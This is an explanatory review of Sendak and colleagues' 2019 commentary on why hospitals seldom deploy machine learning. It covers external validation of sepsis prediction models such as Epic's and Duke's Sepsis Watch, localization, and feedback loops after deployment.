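# "Machine Learning in Health Care: A Critical Appraisal of Challenges and Opportunities" (Sendak et al., 2019)

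## What the 2019 paper says and how it was received

*Machine Learning in Health Care: A Critical Appraisal of Challenges and Opportunities* is a short commentary on why hospitals seldom use machine learning in treating patients. Mark Sendak, Michael Gao, Marshall Nichols, Anthony Lin and Suresh Balu, of Duke University's health innovation institute and medical school in North Carolina, published it on 24 January 2019 in *eGEMs*, a journal on the use of health data. In machine learning, a computer works out a rule for prediction from many past cases, whereas older software followed a rule written by an expert. The resulting model takes in facts about a patient and returns a prediction, such as the risk of kidney failure. By 2019 researchers had built many such models, but hospitals used few of them. The authors attribute this to models that suit only the hospital that supplied the data, the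 expense of preparing that data, a lack of good ways to judge a model once it is in use, and a shortage of people and shared technology to run it.

Sendak and colleagues wrote the commentary as members of a group that builds machine learning tools for health care, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), which Duke's health system launched in 2013. Frontline staff propose projects that fit the leadership's priorities, and DIHI's staff help build the ones it funds and bring them into routine care, as Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues (2023) describe in *Accelerating health system innovation*. Between 2013 and 2021, staff submitted more than 600 proposals, and DIHI supported and put into practice more than 85 projects, including machine learning models and simpler tools such as mobile apps. At the time of the commentary, the group was in its fourth year of machine learning work. Its main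 product was Sepsis Watch, which predicts sepsis in emergency patients and which Duke put into use in November 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and doctors treat it best when they catch it early.

A year later an overlapping team published *A Path for Translation of Machine Learning Products into Healthcare Delivery* (Sendak, D'Arcy et al., 2020), a longer work that readers sometimes confuse with the 2019 commentary. It reviewed 21 machine learning products that teams were bringing into clinical care and divided that process into four phases (design and develop, evaluate and validate, diffuse and scale, continuing monitoring and maintenance). Its disclosure is also relevant to the commentary because it lists four of the commentary's five authors as inventors of the Sepsis Watch model, which Duke had licensed to a company, Cohere Med. None of the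 four held equity in the company.

### Terms and measures

Nearly all the models discussed here use data from the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital records each patient's tests, drugs, measurements and notes. Many, including Sepsis Watch, use deep learning, a kind of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple calculations and adjusts all the layers together until the predictions fit the data. Researchers commonly use three numbers to describe how well a model performs, and a small invented example shows how they differ.

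Suppose an emergency department has 100 patients, 10 of whom will develop sepsis. A model gives every patient a risk score and raises an alert for the 20 highest. Eight of those 20 develop sepsis. The model's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The third measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on where the hospital sets the alert threshold. Pairing each of the 10 patients who will develop sepsis with each of the 90 who will not gives 900 pairs. If the model gives the higher score to the patient with sepsis in 810 of them, the AUROC is 810/900, or 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

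A model can have a good AUROC and still produce many false alerts. In a place where sepsis is rarer, with 10 cases among 1,000 patients, the same model would have the same AUROC and still catch 8 of the cases. But false alerts would rise from 12 among 90 patients without sepsis to 132 among 990, and the positive predictive value would drop to 8 in 140, about 6%.

### The argument in four parts

Sendak and colleagues open with "The Good", a survey of what already worked. The leading American medical journal *JAMA* had published papers on three deep learning models that read images for eye disease or the spread of breast cancer at least as well as clinical experts. Duke's team had trained its sepsis model on tens of millions of data points from its own EHR. Commercial tools were also appearing. Epic, a large American EHR company, offered a platform for running models, and the Food and Drug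 Administration had approved software that helps outline structures in medical images. Many EHRs came with a model that warns when a patient is getting worse. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a well-made model can diagnose very large numbers of patients, and do so better than a person.

Sendak and colleagues begin "The Bad" by arguing that people should not expect the patterns found by machine learning models to shape how clinicians everywhere reason about a disease, as those found by statistical models used to. Developers often train machine learning models on a single hospital's records, which reflect how that hospital tests, treats and documents its patients. In one model of infection with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, some of the leading risk factors at one academic medical center counted as protective at another. Sendak and colleagues think such a model can still help with a particular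 decision in a particular hospital's routine, but the hospital has to pay to try it. Duke had spent $220,000 on a single tool for finding patients at high risk of dialysis. The section ends with a criticism of researchers, almost all of whom, Sendak and colleagues write, work on old data from somewhere else and without the right mix of expertise.

An undated earlier draft on DIHI's website, *Machine Learning in Healthcare* by the same five people, includes a passage about Kaiser Permanente that the journal version lacks. Kaiser, a very large American health system, insisted on a common data model across its regions when it launched its EHR in 2003, and new tools then spread quickly between regions. The example softens the argument about cost because it suggests that the expense results partly from other health systems' choice to put customization ahead of standard data. The draft also describes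 the arrival of Epic's platform in the future tense, "starting in 2018". Much of the commentary's picture of the field therefore dates from about the end of 2017, a year before it appeared in print.

"The Ugly" covers problems for which nobody yet had a settled method. Machine learning researchers normally test a model on data they held back from training. This shows whether the model works on new patients from the same source, but not how it will do elsewhere. That takes external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from a hospital that did not supply its training data. Sendak et al. thought that techniques for transferring a model's learning to a new site needed more work. Until they were ready, each hospital would have to rely on localization, meaning that it retrains or adjusts the model on its own data or finds an outside institution to do so. Monitoring a model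 was no easier, because a new drug or blood analyzer can change the way data arrive and so cause errors further along. It is also hard to confirm that a model works. When doctors act on a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the treatment prevented sepsis or the alert was a false alarm. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model changes treatment and so changes the data that people later use to judge or retrain it.

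The last part, "The Opportunity", addresses health system executives and is mostly about people. The authors borrow Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby's 2015 description of five ways skilled workers can respond to automation. Workers can step up to the larger picture, step aside into work that can't be reduced to rules, step in to adjust and supervise the software, step narrowly into a specialty that no program yet covers, or step forward and build the next generation of tools. Sendak and colleagues fear that financial and cultural pressure will drive clinicians to step narrowly, and they think training in informatics and statistics will at best lead clinicians to step in. They want hospitals to pay for training that lets clinicians step forward. They see academic medical centers as the natural place for it and offer Duke's record as the example. Between 2015 and 2017 the institute trained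 40 undergraduate and master's students, 2 doctoral students and 8 medical students, and the medical students published 9 papers and put 7 technology products into operation. The authors close by asking executives to invest in platforms that can support many models, and to measure success by the growth of productive collaborations between clinical researchers and machine learning experts instead of by the performance of one model at a time.

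The paper is a commentary. The authors did not compare hospitals that took their advice with hospitals that did not, or test whether the obstacles they name are the ones that matter most. Their strongest examples come from Duke, and five of the 15 works in the reference list are by the institute, its students or its collaborators, including the sources for the sepsis model and the $220,000. Such first-hand experience is good evidence that an obstacle exists. It is weaker evidence of how common the obstacle is at hospitals without Duke's staff and budget, and weaker still for the claim that institutions like Duke are the best placed to remove it.

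### The count of forty papers

Sendak et al. support their criticism of researchers with one piece of original data, a review of the 40 papers in the three issues that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* devoted to health care during 2015–2017. One issue was a special feature, and the other two were proceedings of the Machine Learning in Healthcare conference. They checked who had taken part in the research and where the data came from. The results depended heavily on the use of MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a public database of anonymized intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, which researchers anywhere can use without a hospital partner.

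| Feature of the paper | Papers out of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had a clinical collaborator | 23 | 57.5% |
| Used EHR data from outside MIMIC | 10 | 25% |
| Had a clinical collaborator and used locally collected EHR data from outside MIMIC | 7 | 17.5% |

All seven papers in the bottom row came from academic medical centers, and three of them were projects of the authors' own group at Duke. Without those three, the figure is 4 in 37, or 11%. The table also implies that at least 14 of the 40 papers had neither a clinical collaborator nor EHR data from outside MIMIC.

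With only 40 papers, the true share behind that 17.5% could lie anywhere between about 9% and 32%, even if the papers were a random draw from a larger literature. They were not, because a machine learning journal attracts people who want to show a new method, while papers by hospital staff about a tool on their own wards tend to appear in medical journals. *Trends and Focus of Machine Learning Applications for Health Research* (2019), an analysis of papers from a health workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, includes a similar warning that the conference's technical audience may have skewed its sample toward technically novel work. The figures also don't fully support the claim that almost all research lacks the right expertise, since more than half of the papers had a clinical collaborator. Few projects had both a clinician and local data. The other 30 papers did not necessarily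 use MIMIC, since some may have used images or other material from outside the EHR. The count supports a modest conclusion, that few teams in this part of the field during these years worked with clinicians on their own hospital's records.

Researchers have continued to rely on MIMIC, at least in intensive care. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies from before December 2023 that used machine learning to predict acute deterioration in intensive-care patients. Of these, 344 (60.1%) used MIMIC and 119 used eICU, another public American database. Nine in ten of the studies dated from 2018 or later, after the period the Duke group had counted. MIMIC is an intensive-care database, so heavy use in this field is expected, and its share varies by subject. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in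 outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* (2025) found it in 10 of 22 studies. In *Blood biomarker trajectories in ICU-directed prediction models* (2026), about 32% of the studies used MIMIC or eICU. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (2025), which covered models used in and out of intensive care, found that MIMIC-III was the source of 31 of 125 training datasets, just under a quarter, but still the most common single source.

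Sendak and colleagues saw the use of local data as a strength, because a hospital can act on a model of its own patients. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019), which appeared six months later, treats it as a weakness. Only about 51% of the health papers in that analysis used public data, against more than 90% in computer vision and in language processing, and only about 13% released their code, so outsiders could seldom repeat the work. Both complaints can be right, since a model built on private records is hard for anyone else to check, and one built on MIMIC may not address a problem that any ward has. The reproducibility analysis partly supports the Duke group's view, warning that researchers use the few public datasets so often that they risk fitting their methods to the quirks of those datasets.

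Researchers who work at a distance from the hospital face a further risk, which the 2019 paper did not spell out: they may train a model on information that would not be available when the model is used. Ramadan et al. (2025) reviewed published models that use MIMIC to predict patient outcomes during the current hospital stay. In 40.2% of them, the inputs included diagnostic codes that a hospital finalizes only after the patient is discharged. Because these codes reveal part of the answer, such a model scores well on past records but would be of no use at the bedside, where the codes do not yet exist. A colleague who knew how the hospital produces its codes might well have caught the mistake. The published version of the study, *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, notes that the review covered only MIMIC and gives no evidence on how often teams with private data do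 the same.

The other half of the count, clinician involvement, is harder to update because people disagree about what qualifies. Jessica Schwartz and colleagues reviewed research on predictive tools for hospitals and concluded that clinicians seldom took part in the design. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Looking for clinician involvement under the wrong lamp post*, objected that their definition of involvement was too narrow and missed the working relationships between clinical leaders, often co-authors, and the rest of a team. In their *Response*, Schwartz, Moy and colleagues (2021) conceded that they should have written consistently that involvement was "not widely reported", which does not mean it was rare in practice. But they maintained that a clinician who works only in research or management cannot supply what a practicing user of the tool can, and that readers cannot tell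 from an author list which kind of clinician took part. Both points apply to the 2019 count. It may miss clinicians who helped but were not mentioned, and its 23 papers with a clinical collaborator may include some whose collaborator did not have to respond to such tools' alerts in their own work.

### Reception

The commentary has been cited moderately often. Exaly's publication list *Mark P Sendak* (2024) gave it 59 citations as of 1 February 2024, the eighth most among the 19 Sendak papers listed. *Do no harm*, a roadmap for responsible machine learning in health care that Sendak and others published in *Nature Medicine*, also in 2019, had 451 citations. Exaly is one of the smaller citation indexes, so its totals are only a rough guide. An article in *Methods of Information in Medicine* is among the works citing the commentary. Searches for its title on the web and in PubMed, the main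 index of medical research, found no published rebuttal.

The lack of a rebuttal is weak evidence of agreement, since short commentaries rarely draw formal replies. The Duke group continued to make the case in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff et al., 2020). This account of Sepsis Watch begins with the same obstacles, including EHRs that cannot run complex models without heavy investment, and adds the continuing cost of maintaining a model after launch.

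Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, see much the same problems but propose different solutions. They blame the field's incentives, which they say reward technical novelty over benefit to patients. They distinguish machine learning "on healthcare data", which treats medicine as a source of interesting problems, from machine learning "for healthcare", which starts from a clinical need. Sendak and colleagues would probably accept that distinction. But Balagopalan and colleagues defend MIMIC. They think hospitals' fears about sharing data are often exaggerated, and point out that nobody is known to have re-identified a patient from MIMIC since its first release in 1996. They too regret that so much work relies on a few datasets, mostly from large institutions in wealthy places, and want more data opened up, from more kinds of hospital.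 They also disagree with Sendak and colleagues about who should adapt models to each site. They say expensive teams of experts now do this by hand, often repeating others' work, and they want the field to build open, automated tools for it.

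## Whether a model can move from one hospital to another

Sendak and colleagues argue for localization on the grounds that a hospital's habits shape its records. For example, one hospital might order a blood test for lactate, which often rises in sepsis, only when a doctor is worried, while another runs it on almost everyone who comes to the emergency department. The existence of a result is then a warning sign at the first hospital but means very little at the second. A model trained at the first hospital could learn to raise its score whenever staff order the test, and would then give false alarms at the second. More data from the first hospital would not correct this, because the pattern holds there. The commentary therefore concludes that, for the time being, "generalization must be achieved through localization".

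Localization can mean several things, some of which take much more work than others. A hospital might keep a model as it is and only choose its own alert threshold. It might adjust the model's internal weights using its own records, or train a new model from the start. Sendak and colleagues expected the more demanding kind, "mass customization", with models trained and recalibrated for each hospital and even for particular groups of patients.

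### The *C. difficile* study

The commentary's one example is a 2018 study of *C. difficile* infection by Oh, Makar and others, in which some factors were associated with higher risk at one hospital and lower risk at the other. The study's title begins *A Generalizable, Data-Driven Approach*, but "generalizable" refers to the method, which the researchers applied to each hospital's records to obtain a separate model for each. Shenoy, a co-author, drew a similar lesson in HCPLive's *Machine learning model provides rapid prediction of Clostridium difficile risk*, saying that a hospital that wants to use such an algorithm will need its own experts and will have to validate the model on site.

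A risk factor can change direction between hospitals without any difference in biology. Suppose one hospital uses a ward to isolate patients with diarrhea, while another uses the equivalent ward for healthy people recovering from planned surgery. A stay in that ward would raise the predicted risk at the first hospital and lower it at the second, and each model would be accurate for its own patients.

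The reversal is good evidence that doctors should not read such a model as a general account of the disease, but it is weaker evidence about the model's accuracy. When several inputs carry overlapping information, training can weight them differently at each hospital, so an input's weight can change sign while the predictions hardly change. Measuring how much accuracy a model loses in a move requires running the finished model at the second hospital.

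### External tests of the Epic Sepsis Model

Researchers had many chances to test whether Epic's sepsis predictor worked at different hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. It was a fairly simple statistical formula with the same weights for every hospital.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic sepsis model, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019. They found that the model was poor at telling patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, and that its scores did not match the actual risk, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). At the standard alert settings, its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024),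 in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cite those figures and report worse ones from two county emergency departments in Houston. Across 145,885 visits in 2023, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The hospitals displayed the alert only when someone opened the patient's chart, which may explain part of the shortfall.

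Other studies support the localization claim by showing that the same model does well in some places and badly in others. The poor results in Michigan and Houston could not show this alone, because the model might have been poor everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that published AUROCs for the first version range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and others compared the model's performance across nine hospitals in one network. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems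 in sicker patients. If so, some of the variation between hospitals comes from harder cases, and retraining on local data would remove only part of it.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which combines many small decision trees and lets a hospital tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first, and ran the first version silently on the same patients. The second version did better at every site, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

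This improvement does not show how much tuning helps, because Epic changed several things at once. Wong and colleagues suspect that the first version performed worse because it used antibiotics as a predictor and its labels did not follow a clinical definition of sepsis. The second version addressed such problems. All four systems had tuned the model, so the researchers could not tell how it would have performed without tuning. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals near Boston. For the results in the table, both teams used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but Tuttle and colleagues counted only the last eight hours before onset. The thresholds give a sensitivity of 60% at the first four systems and 62% at Tufts.

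| Health system | Tuned locally | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Yes | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Yes | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | Yes | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | Yes | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | No | 3.3% | 0.86 | 25 | 14.5% |

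By this measure, the untuned model at Tufts falls in the middle of the tuned ones, which suggests that tuning may add little, but it does worse than all of them when each score is judged separately. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a doctor has to decide how to respond to the current one without knowing whether it will be the patient's highest. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested whether each score correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and the AUROC dropped to 0.62. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged individual scores at the four tuned sites over periods of 4 and 12 hours.

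The difference between 0.62 and 0.75 could come from tuning, from the methods used or from the patients. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, while Wong and colleagues give one figure for each prediction window. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and high scores were also most common just after arrival. This timing raises the AUROC when early and late scores are pooled, but not when each hour is calculated separately. The teams also used different scales to decide when a patient's organs were failing.

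The definition of sepsis alone can change a model's AUROC by almost as much as the spread between the four health systems in the Wong study. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used.

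Tuning a model cannot remove some differences between hospitals. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore had to leave out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood, and retraining the model cannot make the results available sooner.

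### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Four of the commentary's five authors later helped produce the main evidence against the need for local retraining. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran Duke's sepsis model on records from Summa Health, a community health system in northeast Ohio. Duke had trained the model on its own patients from October 2014 to December 2015. The Summa data covered 205,005 encounters by 101,584 patients at four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, and the researchers concluded that the model was portable, "with little variation" between sites.

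This was a demanding test because the patients came from another state and arrived at least four years after the last of the training data, during a pandemic. Two of the emergency departments were also not attached to a hospital. If the model had mainly learned Duke's habits, it should have ranked patients in Ohio much less accurately than it did. The result counts against a strong reading of the 2019 claim, that every hospital would have to retrain a model before it could work there.

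It is harder to tell whether the model lost accuracy when it moved from Duke to Ohio. Duke had tested it on patients held back from training and on later Duke patients, and Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues published that work in 2020 as *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*. The preprint of the Ohio study, Valan, Prakash and colleagues' *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the Duke AUROC as 0.882 and 0.943 for those two groups in one passage and as 0.83 in another. Depending on which Duke figure is the baseline, the model's accuracy in Ohio improved, stayed about the same or fell slightly at some sites.

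The study was also retrospective, so nobody at Summa acted on the predictions, and it cannot show how the model would have performed with live data. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had signs of inflammation and organ damage and a doctor had ordered a blood culture. If nobody suspected a patient's sepsis, the patient would count as not having it, and flagging that patient would count as an error. This definition also means that the model is partly predicting whether doctors suspected sepsis. The validations of Epic's model have a similar weakness, since their definitions rely on orders for cultures and antibiotics.

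Several of the researchers also had a stake in the result. Three of the 15 authors work for Cohere Med, which holds a license to the model, and four others are among the inventors listed in *A Path for Translation of Machine Learning*. A test by an independent team would carry more weight, though these ties are no reason to reject the figures.

The mix of patients may explain part of the high scores. Emergency departments see many people with minor problems, whom any reasonable model can rank below the seriously ill. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for all patients under the most common research definition of sepsis, but only 0.75 for those admitted to the hospital. The Ohio results fit this pattern. The AUROC was highest, at 0.960, in the standalone department in Green, where about 1% of patients had sepsis. It was 0.919 and 0.906 in the two departments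 attached to hospitals, where almost 4% did. Lyons and colleagues had also found that Epic's model did better where sepsis was less common, though the Ohio preprint reports their finding backwards. When a model moves from a large academic center to community emergency departments, the new patients may be easier to rank, which can hide a drop in performance caused by the change of hospital.

For the same reason, the Ohio scores are not enough to conclude that Sepsis Watch is more accurate than Epic's model, although Wong and colleagues say it performs better overall. The Summa label resembles the definition that gave Epic's model its highest score, 0.94, at Mass General Brigham. Under these similar definitions, the two models look about equally accurate.

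Even a model that ranks patients well can give less useful alerts at one hospital than at another. Valan and colleagues report in the preprint that if each department set its threshold so that one alert in five was correct, the model would catch 76% of sepsis cases at Akron City Hospital's emergency department and 27% at Green. Epic's tuned model reached a sensitivity of 60% at a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Both models needed at least the simplest form of localization, a threshold chosen on local data.

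### Local testing or broader training

One response to this evidence is to test a model at each hospital that plans to use it, rather than try to establish that it is valid in general. Wong and colleagues recommend this for Epic's model, and Ostermayer and colleagues reached the same conclusion in Houston. A good result elsewhere is weak evidence that a model will work at a hospital with different patients and laboratory routines, and a good result at the same hospital can go out of date. In one such test, hospitals at Mass General Brigham ran the model for almost six months without showing its scores to clinicians, and researchers calculated its accuracy week by week. They detected no decline, though six months is a short time to look for one.

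If an imported model does well in local testing, the hospital can use it without retraining it. In this respect, local testing requires less than the 2019 commentary recommended, though it still needs local data and people who can work with them. Its main weakness is that hospitals can reach opposite conclusions from similar results. The staff at Tufts could have reported an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.62 for the same model and patients. Unless hospitals agree on a definition of sepsis and a way of counting predictions, their combined results will not show where a model works.

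Other researchers hope to reduce the need for local work by training on data from many hospitals at once. In the most ambitious version, developers pretrain a general model on a very large collection of EHRs and then adapt it to particular tasks. They expect training to favor patterns that hold everywhere, such as the body's response to infection, because habits peculiar to one hospital will be of little use in predicting outcomes at the others.

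Two studies from 2026 show what this kind of training has to overcome. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, researchers in Germany applied a deep learning model trained on MIMIC-IV, a later release of the Boston intensive-care database, to 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin without retraining it. The AUROC was 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin. The model's inputs included markers for missing measurements, which the researchers acknowledge can encode a hospital's own testing habits. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the Berlin records had no microbiology data, so the team had to identify suspected infections from several days of antibiotic treatment instead.

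Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) tested broader training on a small scale in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*. Septic shock is the most severe form of sepsis, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. The researchers trained the same kind of deep learning model separately on intensive-care records from Boston, from Amsterdam and from both combined, then compared the AUROCs. The AUROC for training and testing in Boston comes from the model's original 2019 study.

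| Training data | Tested in Boston | Tested in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital only | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Both hospitals | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Other hospital only | 0.60 | 0.77 |

These results support localization more directly than the *C. difficile* study does, because Tan and colleagues moved finished models between hospitals and measured how much worse they performed. They also found the same kind of reversal, in which some laboratory results that helped at one hospital became useless or misleading at the other. One reason was missing data, as a common measure of kidney function was absent from 86.5% of Amsterdam's records and 0.5% of Boston's. Training on data from both hospitals recovered much of the lost performance, and the combined model relied more on basic signs such as breathing, heart rate and level of consciousness, as supporters of broad training would expect. But it still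 did worse at each hospital than a model trained only on that hospital's data.

The combined model had also already learned from patients at both hospitals, so the experiment does not show how it would do at a third. An earlier study by Moor and others did test performance at a new site, using intensive-care databases from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. As Valan and colleagues summarize it, the AUROC was 0.84 on patients from the training databases and 0.76 at a new site. Tuning on a small amount of data from the new site helped but did not close the gap. Developers of pretrained models have in mind far more than a handful of databases, and training on more varied data might still produce a model that performs as well at new sites. For now, the results favor broad training followed by some local adjustment over broad training alone.

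To settle this, researchers would need to compare versions of one model on the same patients, at hospitals that supplied none of its original training data. Each hospital would run the original model unchanged, the same model with a new local threshold, the same model tuned on local records, and a model it had trained from scratch. All four would use one definition of sepsis and run on live data without showing alerts to clinicians, and researchers would compare the number of false alerts at equal sensitivity. They should include both small community hospitals and academic medical centers, and repeat the test after a year or two. Wong and colleagues came close to this design when they ran Epic's old model in the background at four health systems, and they could have run an untuned copy of the new model beside it. If a new threshold did nearly as well as full tuning at most hospitals, localization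 would be a modest task that many could manage. If tuning sharply reduced false alerts, especially at the hospitals least like those in the training data, the more demanding reading of the 2019 commentary would be right.

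## Whether a model can be judged and retrained once doctors act on it

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients learns how well the model worked before anyone relied on it. Once the model is in use, the hospital keeps changing its laboratories, drugs and software, which is a reason to retrain the model on recent records. But doctors also start treating patients because of the model's alerts, and those treatments change the records, so retraining can make the model worse.

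### Changes in the incoming data

Sendak and colleagues mention new drugs, blood analyzers and order sets (ready-made lists of tests and treatments that a doctor can order together) as sources of errors. Suppose a laboratory buys an analyzer that records creatinine, a measure of kidney function, under a new code. The program that prepares the model's data looks for the old code, finds nothing and marks the test as missing. If tests were usually missing because nobody was worried about the patient, the model may now give a patient with failing kidneys a lower score. Doctors still see the result in the chart and the model still produces a score, so nobody gets an error message.

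Hospitals can catch many such errors by checking the data before they reach the model. DIHI's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) describes checks for completeness, plausibility and conformance (roughly, whether values are present, believable and in the expected format). In the creatinine example, the share of patients with a result would drop to almost zero overnight. A gradual change in patients or doctors' habits is harder to catch, because every value can be present and correct while its relation to sepsis changes. Such shifts have altered the pattern of sepsis alerts at hospitals, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

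### Cases that treatment prevents

The feedback loop is even harder to detect because the error is in the outcomes, not the inputs. In an invented example, a model flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would develop sepsis without intervention, so its positive predictive value is 20%. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent 80 of those cases. The EHR then shows 120 cases among the flagged patients, and the measured positive predictive value falls to 12%, even though the model is as good as before and the patients are better off. But the records would look the same if the model had deteriorated, only 120 of the flagged patients would have developed sepsis without treatment, and treatment had prevented no cases.

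If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the 80 prevented cases count as patients who looked ill but did not develop sepsis. This damages the model most when treatment works better for some patients than for others. Suppose half of the flagged patients have urinary infections that respond quickly to antibiotics, and half have infections that are harder to treat.

| Flagged patients | Sepsis cases without treatment | Cases prevented | Cases recorded | Risk in the new training data |
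|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with urinary infections | 100 (20%) | 70 | 30 | 6% |
| 500 with other infections | 100 (20%) | 10 | 90 | 18% |
| All 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 80 | 120 | 12% |

Both groups run the same risk without treatment, but the retrained model would estimate the risk for patients with urinary infections at a third of that for the others. If their scores fell below the alert threshold, doctors would no longer get warnings about the patients the warnings had helped most, and many of the 70 prevented cases would return.

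Splitting old data into training and test sets cannot reveal this. If all the records date from before launch, no patient was treated because of an alert, so the feedback loop has not begun. If they date from after launch, the prevented cases count as negatives in both sets, so a model that learns the misleading 12% from the training set will match the 12% in the test set and appear accurate.

The problem is specific to predictions of events that treatment can prevent. Sendak has pointed out in Scientific American that other machine learning systems for health care have already gone through large trials, including one that diagnoses a complication of diabetes. Such a diagnosis is easier to test because a complication the patient already has will still be there after the software gives its answer, so an expert can check it.

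Lenert and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warned that refitting the model may not be the best response. Akhil Vaid of Mount Sinai in New York and others later simulated the effect with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two health systems, as HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports. After retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% in specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. The team also simulated several models used one after another or together, since an alert for kidney injury can change the records used to train another model to predict death. No updating method worked in every case. The losses depend on the simulation's assumptions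 about how doctors respond and how much treatment helps, so losses at a real hospital could be smaller or larger.

A fall in measured accuracy at least prompts someone to investigate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) is about models that do harm while remaining accurate. For example, a model might predict that a certain kind of patient will die even with intensive care. If doctors then withhold it, more of those patients die, and the records appear to confirm the prediction. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would not detect the harm.

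### Models that read doctors' suspicions

Doctors' decisions also affect a model's scores before any alert appears. In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan examined the scores that Epic's sepsis model had given in routine use to about 77,000 hospitalized adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. Across the whole hospital stay, the model's AUROC was 0.87, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, little better than guessing, when they used only predictions from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

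The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reveal whether clinicians already think a patient has sepsis. A model that uses orders for cultures or antibiotics, for example, can score well without giving doctors new information. Some of the drop would probably occur with any model, because doctors order cultures early for patients with obvious signs, which leaves the harder cases in the comparison. But an alert is most useful in those harder cases, so the lower figures better reflect its value.

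### Remedies and their costs

A hospital can avoid the feedback loop before launch by running a model silently. Nobody treats patients based on the scores, so the hospital can check their accuracy against what happens to the patients. DIHI tested a newer model, which predicts when a hospital patient will deteriorate, on live data throughout 2024 and switched on the alerts at Duke University Hospital in May 2025. Silent running delays any benefit patients might get from the alerts, and it cannot show what happens after the alerts go live.

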